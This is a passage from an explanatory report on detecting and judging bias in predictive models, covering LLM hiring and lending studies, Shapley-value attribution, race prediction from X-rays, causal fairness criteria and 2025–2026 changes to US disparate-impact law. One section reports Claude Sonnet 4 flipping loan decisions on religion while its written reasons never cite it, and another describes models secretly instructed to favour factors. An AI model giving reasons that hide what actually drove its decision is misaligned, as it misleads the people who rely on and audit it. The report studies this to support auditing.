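The results also seem to conflict with those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found almost no effect of names on shortlisting. Their models were newer, and they switched off written reasoning where they could. Their use of only twelve profiles per field may also explain part of the difference, because a name can change only a close decision, and so few profiles may include few close decisions. A result from either study is weak evidence about another model, or about the same model on different applications.

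To test how much the pipeline misses, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to favor or disfavor 20 factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The pipeline detected 85% of the secret biases (34 of 40), identified the direction of each correctly, and correctly excluded all the open ones. It missed the other six because the model checking for citations counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. The detection rate in real use is probably lower than 85%, because biases planted by instruction may be easier to find than those a model acquires in training, and the pipeline can't find a factor that no person or model proposes.

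The researchers use "bias" in the descriptive sense. They state that their method does not judge whether a factor is illegitimate, and that users should treat a detected factor as a candidate for further audit, not a finding of discrimination. For example, fluent English could be relevant to some jobs and irrelevant to most loans, but the method's arithmetic is the same in both cases.

### What a model's written reasons are worth

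Two loan applications in the study differ only by a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, describing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Neither answer gave religion as a reason. Across all 2,500 applications, minority religious affiliation raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

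Either explanation would satisfy a loan officer who read only that one, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Written reasoning can therefore alert an investigator to a bias that it mentions, but reasoning that does not mention a protected attribute is poor evidence that the attribute had no effect.

A model's mention of a factor can also mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant to the decision. The pipeline counts such a dismissal as citing the factor and may drop the factor, even if it still affects the decision. That is why Grok has no detected biases in admissions, and this result shouldn't be taken as evidence that it is unbiased there.

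More reasoning does not reliably solve the problem either. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, with a related model without that training, and found the same number of uncited biases in both models' loan decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models.

### Dividing a score among the features

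A model that works on a table of features usually gives no written reasons, so investigators often use feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the credit or blame for a particular score. The most popular version uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a jointly earned payoff among players.

Start with the average score of all applicants. Reveal one person's features one at a time, and note how much the expected score changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, feature i receives

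φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where N is the number of features, the sum runs over all N! orders, S is the set of features revealed before i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The shares add up to the difference between this person's score and the average.

v(S) is the difficult part because the model needs a value for every feature, including those still hidden. The interventional method fills in the hidden features with values from the whole dataset, regardless of what is known about the person. The conditional method uses only values that fit the known features. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the two methods agree only when the features are independent of one another, which they seldom are.

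An extreme case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that 40% of a lender's applicants work part-time, and that in its data these are exactly the women. Let x₁ be 1 for part-time workers and x₂ be 1 for women, so the two features are always equal. Three models all deduct 10 points from the same people:

| Model | Interventional shares for a woman | Conditional shares for a woman |
| --- | --- | --- |
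| −10x₁ (part-time work only) | part-time −6, sex 0 | part-time −3, sex −3 |
| −5x₁ − 5x₂ (average of both) | part-time −3, sex −3 | part-time −3, sex −3 |
| −10x₂ (sex only) | part-time 0, sex −6 | part-time −3, sex −3 |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the interventional share for models like these, which add up weighted features, as the feature's weight multiplied by its value minus the average. In the model that uses only part-time work, that feature's share is −10 × (1 − 0.4) = −6, and sex gets 0 because its weight is zero. The conditional shares are averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. The average deduction is 4 points. Whichever feature comes first also reveals the other, so the expected deduction rises to 10 and the second feature adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets −6 in one order and 0 in the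 other, which averages to −3.

All three models treat every applicant in the data identically, but the interventional explanations range from "sex played no part" to "sex explains everything". The conditional explanations don't distinguish a model that ignores sex from one that uses only sex. Both kinds of explanation are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional method in effect tests the models on men who work part-time, from whom they deduct 10, 5 and 0 points. The records contain no such men, so past decisions can't reveal this difference. It would matter to a court asking whether the lender used sex, and to the first part-time man who applied.

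Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that, under the conditional method, a feature's share also depends on which features the auditor lists. If an audit of these models lists only sex, the share of sex is −6. If the audit adds part-time work, the share of sex becomes −3, although the model is the same. The weakness of the interventional method is that it tests the model on combinations that never occur in training, where a complicated model's output may be close to arbitrary. A dishonest developer can exploit this by making a model behave well on just those artificial cases.

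These problems also occur in real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features. The conditional method also gave credit to the seven features the model did not use. They warn that someone checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues consider this behavior useful, because credit for an excluded feature can show that the model depends on it through proxies.

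They also tested which explanations would help loan applicants. Using records from a lending site, they changed each person's features to the average, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional rankings, because following the conditional rankings meant changing some features the model didn't use. The interventional method is therefore the better guide to what a model uses for someone about to edit it. The conditional method is more useful for finding proxies, and a large disagreement between the two suggests that some features are standing in for others.

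### Race in medical images

An image consists of pixels, not named features. Attribution methods can mark the influential pixels on a heat map, but someone still has to recognize what the marked area contains.

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found a case where nobody could identify what the models relied on. They trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists generally believed to be impossible. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a random member of a group a higher score for that group than it gives a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On chest X-rays, the networks scored 0.97 to 0.99 on images from the same collections as their training data and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from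 elsewhere. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The obvious explanations failed. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The team then degraded the chest X-rays to find out where the information was:

| Change to the images | AUC for race |
| --- | --- |
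| Dimming the brightest pixels to hide bone density | 0.95 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Reducing the resolution to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Reducing the resolution to 4 × 4 pixels | low, but better than chance |
| Adding noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Covering the areas that heat maps marked as important | 0.67 or higher |

Removing any one of nine squares from an image made no real difference to how well the networks predicted race, and a single square was often nearly as good as the whole image. The networks could also predict race from images filtered to keep only broad shapes or only fine texture, including some that no longer looked like X-rays even to the radiologists on the team.

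In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, to judge patients' race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did only slightly better than guessing. A simple classifier on top of an existing X-ray model trained without race labels identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

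Later work has narrowed down the cue without fully identifying it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reviews studies showing that the distribution of gray levels alone can reveal race, and that the position in which technicians take the image contributes a good deal. *RadDiff* (2026) likewise attributes the predictions largely to how hospitals take the images rather than to biology. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traced most of the information to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artifacts. But in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models could not predict race accurately from heart ultrasound, and their limited success came through other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

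*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2022 study, showed that information about race is available to a diagnostic model, but not that the model uses it to make diagnoses. The team trained a network to detect disease, froze it and added a new final layer, which could then identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. In the journal version, Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use this capability to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments do not establish that.

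Sutariya and Petersen explain why finding racial information in a diagnostic model does not show that the model uses it. In one study they review, diagnostic models carried about as much racial information as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The information may enter with the image and pass through without affecting the diagnosis.

Investigators can't swap the race on an X-ray as they would swap a name, so they need another experiment to find out whether a model uses such information. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, adapted the idea of matching to age and sex. Sharma removed information about both from the internal numbers of six image models, and their disease predictions got worse in all 12 combinations of model and task. This could mean the models used age as a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased. It could also mean aging and disease change the eye in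 similar ways, so that removing information about one removes some information about the other.

Sharma therefore paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age, and of the same sex where there was enough data. Within these pairs, age no longer helps predict the disease, so a model gains nothing from using it as a shortcut, while a real biological overlap would still matter. The loss of accuracy, which had been as high as 0.09 AUC in one glaucoma dataset, became too small to detect in any dataset. Sharma concluded that the models had been using shortcuts. Askari and Golnari (2026) found in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* that removing sex, age and race information from chest X-ray models reduced the gaps between age groups in how often a model called sick patients healthy, which also suggests that the models' use of age contributed to those gaps.

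For race, the best recent evidence points instead to a shared threshold applied to groups whose scores differ overall. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models separately in each of two hospitals. No model was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in any racial group. But false positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical difference was 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the condition at the first hospital and 6 at the second. Some groups had higher scores overall, so the same threshold flagged more of their healthy members. The pattern appeared even when the part of the model that processes images had random, untrained weights.

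The higher scores are still unexplained. They could come from a racial shortcut, but also from differences in age or other illnesses. The lender's calibrated model produced unequal false positive rates without a shortcut, because more of group A was in the higher score bands. A hospital that heard of the 2022 result and tried to remove race from its model could therefore do a lot of work without reducing the false alarms.

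## Deciding which predictive factors are unfair to use

Once a team knows which factors produce a gap, it has to decide which of them the model may keep using. The team won't be able to settle this by studying the same records more closely, because very different histories can produce identical records.

### Three worlds behind one table

In the lender's table, each score band had the same chance of repayment in both groups. The low band, where that chance was 0.4, held half of group B but only a fifth of group A. Suppose the score depends mostly on income, and the lender learned these repayment rates from its old loans and from a trial in which it lent to a random sample of low scorers. At least three different situations would produce this table.

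In one case, the records are accurate. People in group B earn less because employers and schools excluded their parents and grandparents, and people who earn less miss more payments.

In another case, the records overstate defaults in group B. Perhaps most of group B's loans go through a collection company that reports a default after 30 days, while the branches that serve group A wait 90 days. Suppose one in five of group B's recorded defaulters repaid in full. Group B's true repayment rate is then 67.2%, not the recorded 59%.

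Even if the records are right, the score may measure group B's finances poorly. Many people in group B may rent their homes, work for cash and have no credit card. Their files then contain little to distinguish a reliable borrower from an unreliable one, so the model puts both in the low band.

| World | The 500 low-band applicants in group B | Where the evidence would be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate records, unjust history | 200 would repay, as the records suggest | Past wages, schooling and lending |
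| Over-recorded defaults | 260 would repay, but the records count 60 of them as defaulters | Original payment ledgers |
| Poor measurement | 200 have a 0.7 chance of repaying and 300 have a 0.2 chance | New information, such as rent payments |

The score would pass a calibration test in all three cases. If the lender over-records defaults, group B applicants with a score of 0.4 actually have a 52% chance of repaying, but the test doesn't reveal this because it compares the score with the same faulty records. If the lender measures group B poorly, the score is right on average, but the lender refuses 200 people who are as safe as the medium-band applicants it approves. Approving them would raise group B's selection rate to 70% and the impact ratio from 0.625 to 0.875.

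The lender could check for over-recorded defaults by drawing a random sample of defaulted loans from each group and having staff who don't know the borrower's group compare them with the payment ledgers, using one definition of default. It could check for poor measurement by collecting rent or bank-account records for a sample of applicants and seeing whether these distinguish among applicants in group B's low band more sharply than among those in group A's. It may find both problems. If it finds neither, the difference in repayment is probably real, but the lender still won't know why it exists. To find out, it needs historical evidence, such as whether employers paid group B less for the same qualifications.

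The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias*, divides the causes of skewed data in a similar way. Johnson imagines a program that learns that elderly people are bad with computers. Its developer may have collected the data at a library on a day when high-school students were teaching residents of an assisted-living facility to use social media. The person who labeled the data may have been prejudiced. Or the pattern may hold in the whole population, perhaps because of how society treats old people. Careful collection prevents the first two problems but not the third, which Johnson thinks causes many real cases of algorithmic bias.

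Suppose auditors and historians have answered every factual question and found that the records are accurate and the history was unjust. If the lender approves everyone in group B's low band, about 300 of the 500 will default, which hurts them as well as the lender. If it refuses them all, people who lost income through exclusion also lose access to credit. Someone has to bear a harm that neither the lender nor the applicants created, and further measurement cannot determine who should.

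### The proxy problem

Johnson argues that a lender usually can't keep group membership from influencing its decisions just by deleting it from the files. Johnson calls this difficulty the Proxy Problem, and argues that stronger measures risk making the model less accurate and that there is no purely algorithmic solution.

Deleting a factor fails because a learned model can act as if it had a rule about a group without containing one. Johnson uses the example of a nearest-neighbor program, which classifies a new person by a vote among the most similar people in its data. If most of an older person's five nearest neighbors are bad with computers, the program puts that person in the same category, although its code only calculates distance. If age is then replaced with trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65, the program no longer refers to age but still sorts people in much the same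 way.

A model will reconstruct a deleted protected attribute only if the attribute helps predict the label and the remaining features carry information about it. If men and women with otherwise identical files repay equally often, reconstructing sex from the other columns would not improve the model's predictions. The model must also be retrained after the deletion. St George's could have removed the 15-point penalty for non-European names from Franglen's program, and no new rule would have replaced it. But a modern model with hundreds of features will often meet the first two conditions, and developers usually retrain it.

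Proxies also differ in whether they predict an outcome in their own right or only because they correlate with a sensitive trait. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) describes a hypothetical from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz in which a health insurer's model raises premiums for people who visit a free website about a genetic mutation. The visits predict claims only because people with the mutation are more likely to visit. Income, by contrast, can predict repayment in its own right and also correlate with race. A lender that bans every factor correlated with race will therefore lose income as well as the factors that predict repayment only because of that correlation.

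Johnson suggests curating the training data so that a suspect feature no longer predicts the label. In Johnson's example, a program learns from past presidential candidates that people who dress in a feminine way are not presidential, and adding enough counterexamples breaks the pattern. But some suspect features are also informative, so ignoring them can reduce accuracy. For example, a philosophy department might hide applicants' names and rely on their publications. In one study that Johnson cites, women wrote only 14–16% of the journal papers, although they made up about 25% of philosophy faculty. The criterion therefore disadvantages women, but a committee that ignored publications would know less about each applicant's research.

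The lender currently makes 1,300 loans, of which 1,050 are repaid and 250 default. If it ignored every feature and chose 1,300 applicants by lottery, it could expect about 865 to repay and 435 to default. That increase of about 185 defaults is the upper limit on the effect of dropping features, and dropping a single proxy would normally add far fewer.

Removing an unfair factor might not make predictions less accurate. If the records exaggerate defaults in group B, a feature that predicts those false defaults raises the model's measured accuracy but makes it worse at predicting repayment, so removing the feature would improve the model's real accuracy. Where the problem is poor measurement, adding rent records can both reduce the gap between groups and improve the predictions. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy is hardest to avoid when the records are accurate and the available features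 are already good. Even then, Johnson notes that "accuracy" depends on a standard of success that past discrimination may have shaped, as when a university judges candidates by their chance of getting tenure under its old criteria.

The legal article *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* supports Johnson's conclusion that no purely algorithmic solution exists, arguing that no formal property makes a variable a proxy for race. Strength of correlation is not an adequate test, since online purchases or location data may reveal race better than a ZIP code does. US courts have called geography and ancestry racial proxies, but have declined to say the same of pending criminal charges or certain hairstyles heavily associated with race. A programmer who excludes every feature whose correlation with race is above 0.3 is also judging what is acceptable, but with less justification than a judge would give.

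The conclusion is sound, but it depends heavily on the word "purely." People have to decide which connections between group and score are acceptable. After that, much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering.

### When an accurate prediction wrongs someone

Nobody seriously defends refusing a loan because of a false record. Philosophers disagree mainly about cases in which the record is true.

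Brian Hedden defends accurate prediction in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment about coins. Each person has a coin with its chance of landing heads printed on it and goes into one of two rooms. Someone then predicts heads for every coin more likely than not to land heads. The predictor uses exactly the right information and ignores the rooms, so nobody has grounds for complaint. Yet the error rates can differ between the rooms if they contain different mixtures of coins.

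The same thing happens if the 2,000 applicants in the lender's table are replaced, in the same proportions, with coins whose chances of heads are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Predicting heads for every 0.7 and 0.9 coin treats nobody unfairly, but the false positive rate in one room is about twice the rate in the other. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

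Insurers have long held a related view, called actuarial fairness, that each customer's premium should match that customer's expected losses, whatever the cause of the risk. Kassam and Marino point out that, on this view, Black people should in principle pay more if racism worsens their health and makes their treatment more expensive. Defenders make the practical argument that an insurer charging everyone the average loses its healthiest customers to cheaper rivals and then has to raise its price. They add that if a society wants sick people to pay less, it can subsidize them openly through taxes, which spreads the cost more evenly than leaving it to whichever insurer those people happen to approach.

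Unlike the coins in the example, borrowers have no printed chance of repayment. The lender estimates one from whatever it has chosen to record, and two calibrated scores can give the same person 0.4 and 0.7. The example also leaves out any history of injustice, which matters in lending. Hedden can answer that an unjust history is a fault in society, or perhaps in what people do with a prediction, and that the prediction itself remains fair. This answer is consistent, but it gives little guidance to a lender, who has to decide what to do with the prediction.

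In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), Deborah Hellman argues that people have a moral reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, particularly when they use its effects as their grounds for acting. An insurer that charges a woman more for life insurance because her partner beats her may be right about the risk, but it still makes her pay for having been a victim. On this view, a lender does something similar when it refuses people in group B because they have low incomes that resulted from exclusion, even if the lender played no part in that exclusion.

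Taken as a strict rule, this duty would forbid too much. Almost every qualification has some injustice in its history, and a hospital shouldn't employ an untrained surgeon, however unfair the reason for the lack of training. Hellman can reply that the duty is one reason among others, which patients' lives easily outweigh but a slightly higher profit margin may not. A harder objection is that a lender sees incomes but not their causes. A low earner in group B may have lost nothing through discrimination, while one in group A may have had an employer who stole wages. Helping everyone in group B would miss this difference, and investigating each applicant's life would be expensive and intrusive.

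Kassam and Marino avoid the problem of individual histories by looking at consequences. They argue that people should judge a use of an algorithm by whether it deepens or reduces existing racial stratification, and that equal error rates can't show this. By this test, the same gap might matter more in mortgages, which build wealth, than in store credit. Applying the test requires forecasting how the model's effects will compare with those of the alternative. A model with a large gap may still reduce stratification if it replaces loan officers who were worse. A defender could say that lenders already forecast people's behavior and could try to forecast their own effects. But the test can justify refusing an applicant for the sake of a wider pattern, and that applicant may reasonably feel that the explanation doesn't address their own case.

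Other philosophers argue that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. Hellman's earlier book, *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans them, and that whether a distinction demeans depends on its social meaning, not anyone's intentions. Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) focuses on whether the decision-maker gives proper weight to a person's interests and autonomy. These accounts explain why a surname penalty of two percentage points can seem worse than a much larger gap due to income.

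People can show disrespect by deciding to deploy a model or keep it, even though the model itself has no attitudes and often nobody can see its rules. The staff at St George's who knew about the name penalty and failed to report it showed how little they valued the applicants' interests. The disrespect account gives less guidance about a lender that regrets the low incomes in group B, has looked for better information and still relies on income.

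Many rejected applicants would object that the lender should have judged them as individuals. Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) gives the standard reply that all such judgments rest on generalizations. A lender that looks only at an applicant's own missed payments still relies on what other people with missed payments went on to do.

A more modest form of the complaint can survive this reply. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that one can reasonably get. On this view, a lender that could cheaply collect rent records but doesn't wrongs the reliable renters it refuses. Eidelson adds that decision-makers should give weight to how people have run their lives, which favors payment history over birthplace. However, people's choices also reflect their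 circumstances. Kassam and Marino cite Cathy O'Neil's example of a worker with a low-paid job and an unpredictable schedule, who has few alternatives to driving through neighborhoods that an insurer's tracking system counts as dangerous. The insurer still records these trips as a driving habit.

In practice, these accounts conflict less often than the debate over them suggests. If a lender has over-recorded defaults or failed to collect cheap, useful information, it has a reason to change the model under nearly all of them. They conflict when the records are accurate and the measurement is good, but the history is unjust. A lender should therefore investigate the facts before it argues about principle. If the accounts still conflict, the consequences of error seem a better guide than any single account. Hellman's reason is stronger when an approval would cost a bank a little money than when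 it would probably leave a family with a debt it can't repay.

### Drawing the line with causes

Computer scientists have tried to state these judgments precisely by drawing diagrams of what causes what. In a diagram for the lender, an arrow runs from group to income, because past exclusion lowered incomes in group B, and another runs from group to neighborhood. Income has arrows to repayment and to the model's score. Neighborhood has an arrow to the score, because the model has learned to use it as a hint about income that the file leaves out, but it has no arrow to repayment. Group therefore affects the score by two paths, one through income and one through neighborhood.

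*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) lets the modeler mark a variable as "resolving" to accept the protected attribute's influence through it. Discrimination is "unresolved" if at least one path from the attribute reaches the score without passing through a resolving variable. Suppose the attribute affects a lender's score through income and neighborhood. If the lender marks only income as resolving, it can keep the path through income but must block the one through neighborhood. If it decides that the income gap is too unjust to use, it leaves income unmarked and must block both paths.

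They apply this to 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and the gap largely disappeared within departments. Marking the choice of department as resolving clears the university of discrimination. But someone who believes that hostile departments drove women away could refuse to mark it, and the same diagram would then show discrimination.

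Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that no criterion calculated only from the joint statistics of group, features, outcomes and predictions can in general determine whether the best predictor has unresolved discrimination. They proved this by constructing two causal diagrams that generate identical data, only one of which has unresolved discrimination. As with the lender's table, an analyst can't tell from the data which diagram is correct and has to get the causal arrows from another source.

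*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, sets a stricter standard. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if it would give the same score had that person belonged to another group, with the consequences of that change worked through. In symbols,

P(Ŷ under A = a equals y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ under A = a′ equals y | X = x, A = a)

for every score y and every alternative group a′. Ŷ is the model's output, A is the protected attribute, and X stands for the person's other recorded features. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual group is a. Only the group imagined in the calculation changes.

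Suppose the average income is $50,000 in group A, and the causal model states that belonging to group B lowers a person's income by $10,000. An applicant from group B earns $45,000. The test has three steps:

1. Infer what is particular to this person. The applicant earns $5,000 more than the $40,000 average in group B.
2. Change the group to A in the causal model and leave that $5,000 alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on group. Income becomes $55,000, and the model scores the applicant again.

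A model that bases its score directly on income will fail, because the new score is higher. To pass, a model can use only the $5,000, which means giving the same score to someone from group B who earns $45,000 and someone from group A who earns $55,000. This requires the applicant's group as an input, so it is nearly the opposite of deleting group membership from the file.

The standard can conflict with calibration. The applicant with $45,000 may well be less likely to repay than the one with $55,000, although both get the same score, because rent and food cost the same whatever caused a low income. When Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of US law students, a model that used every feature had a root-mean-square error of 0.873. Leaving out race and sex raised the error to 0.894, and two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, a modest 5–6% higher than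 the model that used every feature. But the fairness of those two models depends on the causal assumptions the researchers chose, which no one can confirm from the grades alone.

In *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal diagrams themselves. An arrow from sex to choice of department implies that sex is separate from its social consequences, so that a modeler could change a person's sex and see how the consequences change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that what people study, what others expect of them and what work they get are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. The same objection applies to race, because it isn't clear what remains to have an effect if a modeler excludes neighborhood, schooling, ancestry and the way other people behave.

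In the 1920s, when US federal law allowed only white people and people of African origin to naturalize, courts had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was white. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* notes that the question sent to the Supreme Court described Thind by caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace. Judges were using what are now called proxies to decide a person's race. A statistician who tries to remove the effect of race from birthplace assumes that the two were separate to begin with, which this case calls into question.

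Causal modelers have a partial answer in Maya Sen and Omar Wasow's *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), which proposes treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary. For example, an investigator can change the name on an application and get a meaningful result without any theory of what race is. But a lender that runs this test learns only whether its model reacts to names. To decide whether income is a fair basis for lending, the lender needs to know how the racial income gap arose and what it owes to the people affected. Drawing a causal diagram forces the lender to state its assumptions on both questions, which is useful even if Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that the arrows are a simplification.

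### Business necessity in US law

US disparate-impact law applies a narrower test, whether the organization needs the practice. The Supreme Court established this test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company, in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. After generations of segregated schooling, these requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. White employees who had got those jobs before the requirements existed were doing them well without diplomas. The Court ruled that an employer can't use a requirement that excludes Black applicants unless it is related to job performance.

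Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991, and it now has three stages:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that an alternative with less impact would serve the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

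As Kassam and Marino explain, a strength test that favors men can be lawful for firefighters but not for teachers, whose work doesn't require such strength.

Federal lending rules used a similar "effects test" for almost fifty years. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces it to a 1977 regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official commentary, the test was whether a practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate impact. Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. The lender could probably keep the minimum if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness at that level of credit.

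This test would give different results in the lender's three worlds. If the lender has over-recorded defaults, a plaintiff can challenge its proof that the score predicts repayment. If it has measured group B poorly, rent records are the alternative that produces less disparity. But if the records are accurate and no better information exists, the lender will usually win, however unjust the history behind them. Even in *Griggs*, Duke Power lost because it couldn't show that its requirements predicted good work, although the Court mentioned the inferior education that Black residents had received in segregated schools. So the law mostly penalizes organizations for using poor criteria and imposes little duty on them to repair past injustice.

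Learned models make the second stage easier to pass. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a model built to find predictive features will nearly always appear job related. If a court accepts any correlation with the label as proof of necessity, its decision depends on how the label was chosen, so it also needs to ask whether the label measures what matters. That question became important when a health program used patients' past costs as a measure of their medical needs. The search for alternatives is therefore the most effective stage, because a developer can train many models on the same task, and some will have nearly the same accuracy and a smaller gap between groups.

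### Disparate-impact law at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this test. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

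The change that matters most to the lender is a final rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued on 22 April 2026, which removed the effects test and stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). It took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*. The rule also stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which some lenders had created to help groups with poor access to loans. In May the bureau removed prices and reasons for denial from the data its small-business lending rule collects, so outsiders will have less evidence about why a gap exists.

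The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has announced that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent its proposal to rescind its hiring guidelines to the White House for review. The commission approved the final rule in December, according to SHRM. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved more slowly. In January 2026, it proposed removing its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the matter to the courts, a proposal Husch Blackwell described as still pending after the FTC's announcement. In August, HUD (2026) proposed removing similar provisions from its Title VI rules.

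HUD's August document sets out the government's case. It cites *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court read Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. It also makes the constitutional argument that an organization liable for unintended gaps has to measure outcomes by race, and may then treat people differently by race to eliminate the gaps. This can happen with some repairs. A lender that adds points to every application from group B, for example, has plainly used group membership. The argument is much weaker against a lender that starts counting rent payments for everybody, which changes the gap without treating any applicant differently by race.

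The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order describes disparate-impact liability as a theory that differences in outcomes indicate unlawful discrimination. This omits the second stage of the test, in which, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* states, an employer is not liable if business necessity justifies the effect. The FTC's objection is stronger. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the agency considers the analysis "virtually limitless" because almost any neutral policy affects groups differently. An employer may indeed have to defend many harmless practices, and even a successful defense costs money. In response to HUD's January proposal, the California Civil Rights Department (2026) said the doctrine reaches "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus" that are hard to prove as disparate treatment. This seems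 especially relevant to opaque models, where evidence of intent may not exist.

Agencies can change their rules and priorities, but they can't repeal a statute. Title VII still includes disparate-impact liability, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does too. The Court has never directly decided whether ECOA does. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the CFPB rule in federal court on 29 October 2026. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the hiring guidelines doesn't settle the matter for employers either, because it is only an opinion, as National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) stresses.

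States differ on disparate-impact liability. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have passed laws that expressly include it, according to American Banker. AFSA's *September White Paper* (2026), from a lenders' trade association, reports that a similar effort stalled in Delaware. By contrast, Texas's AI law states that a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show an intent to discriminate, according to the National Law Review. State protections may also face a federal challenge, because the 2025 order told the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

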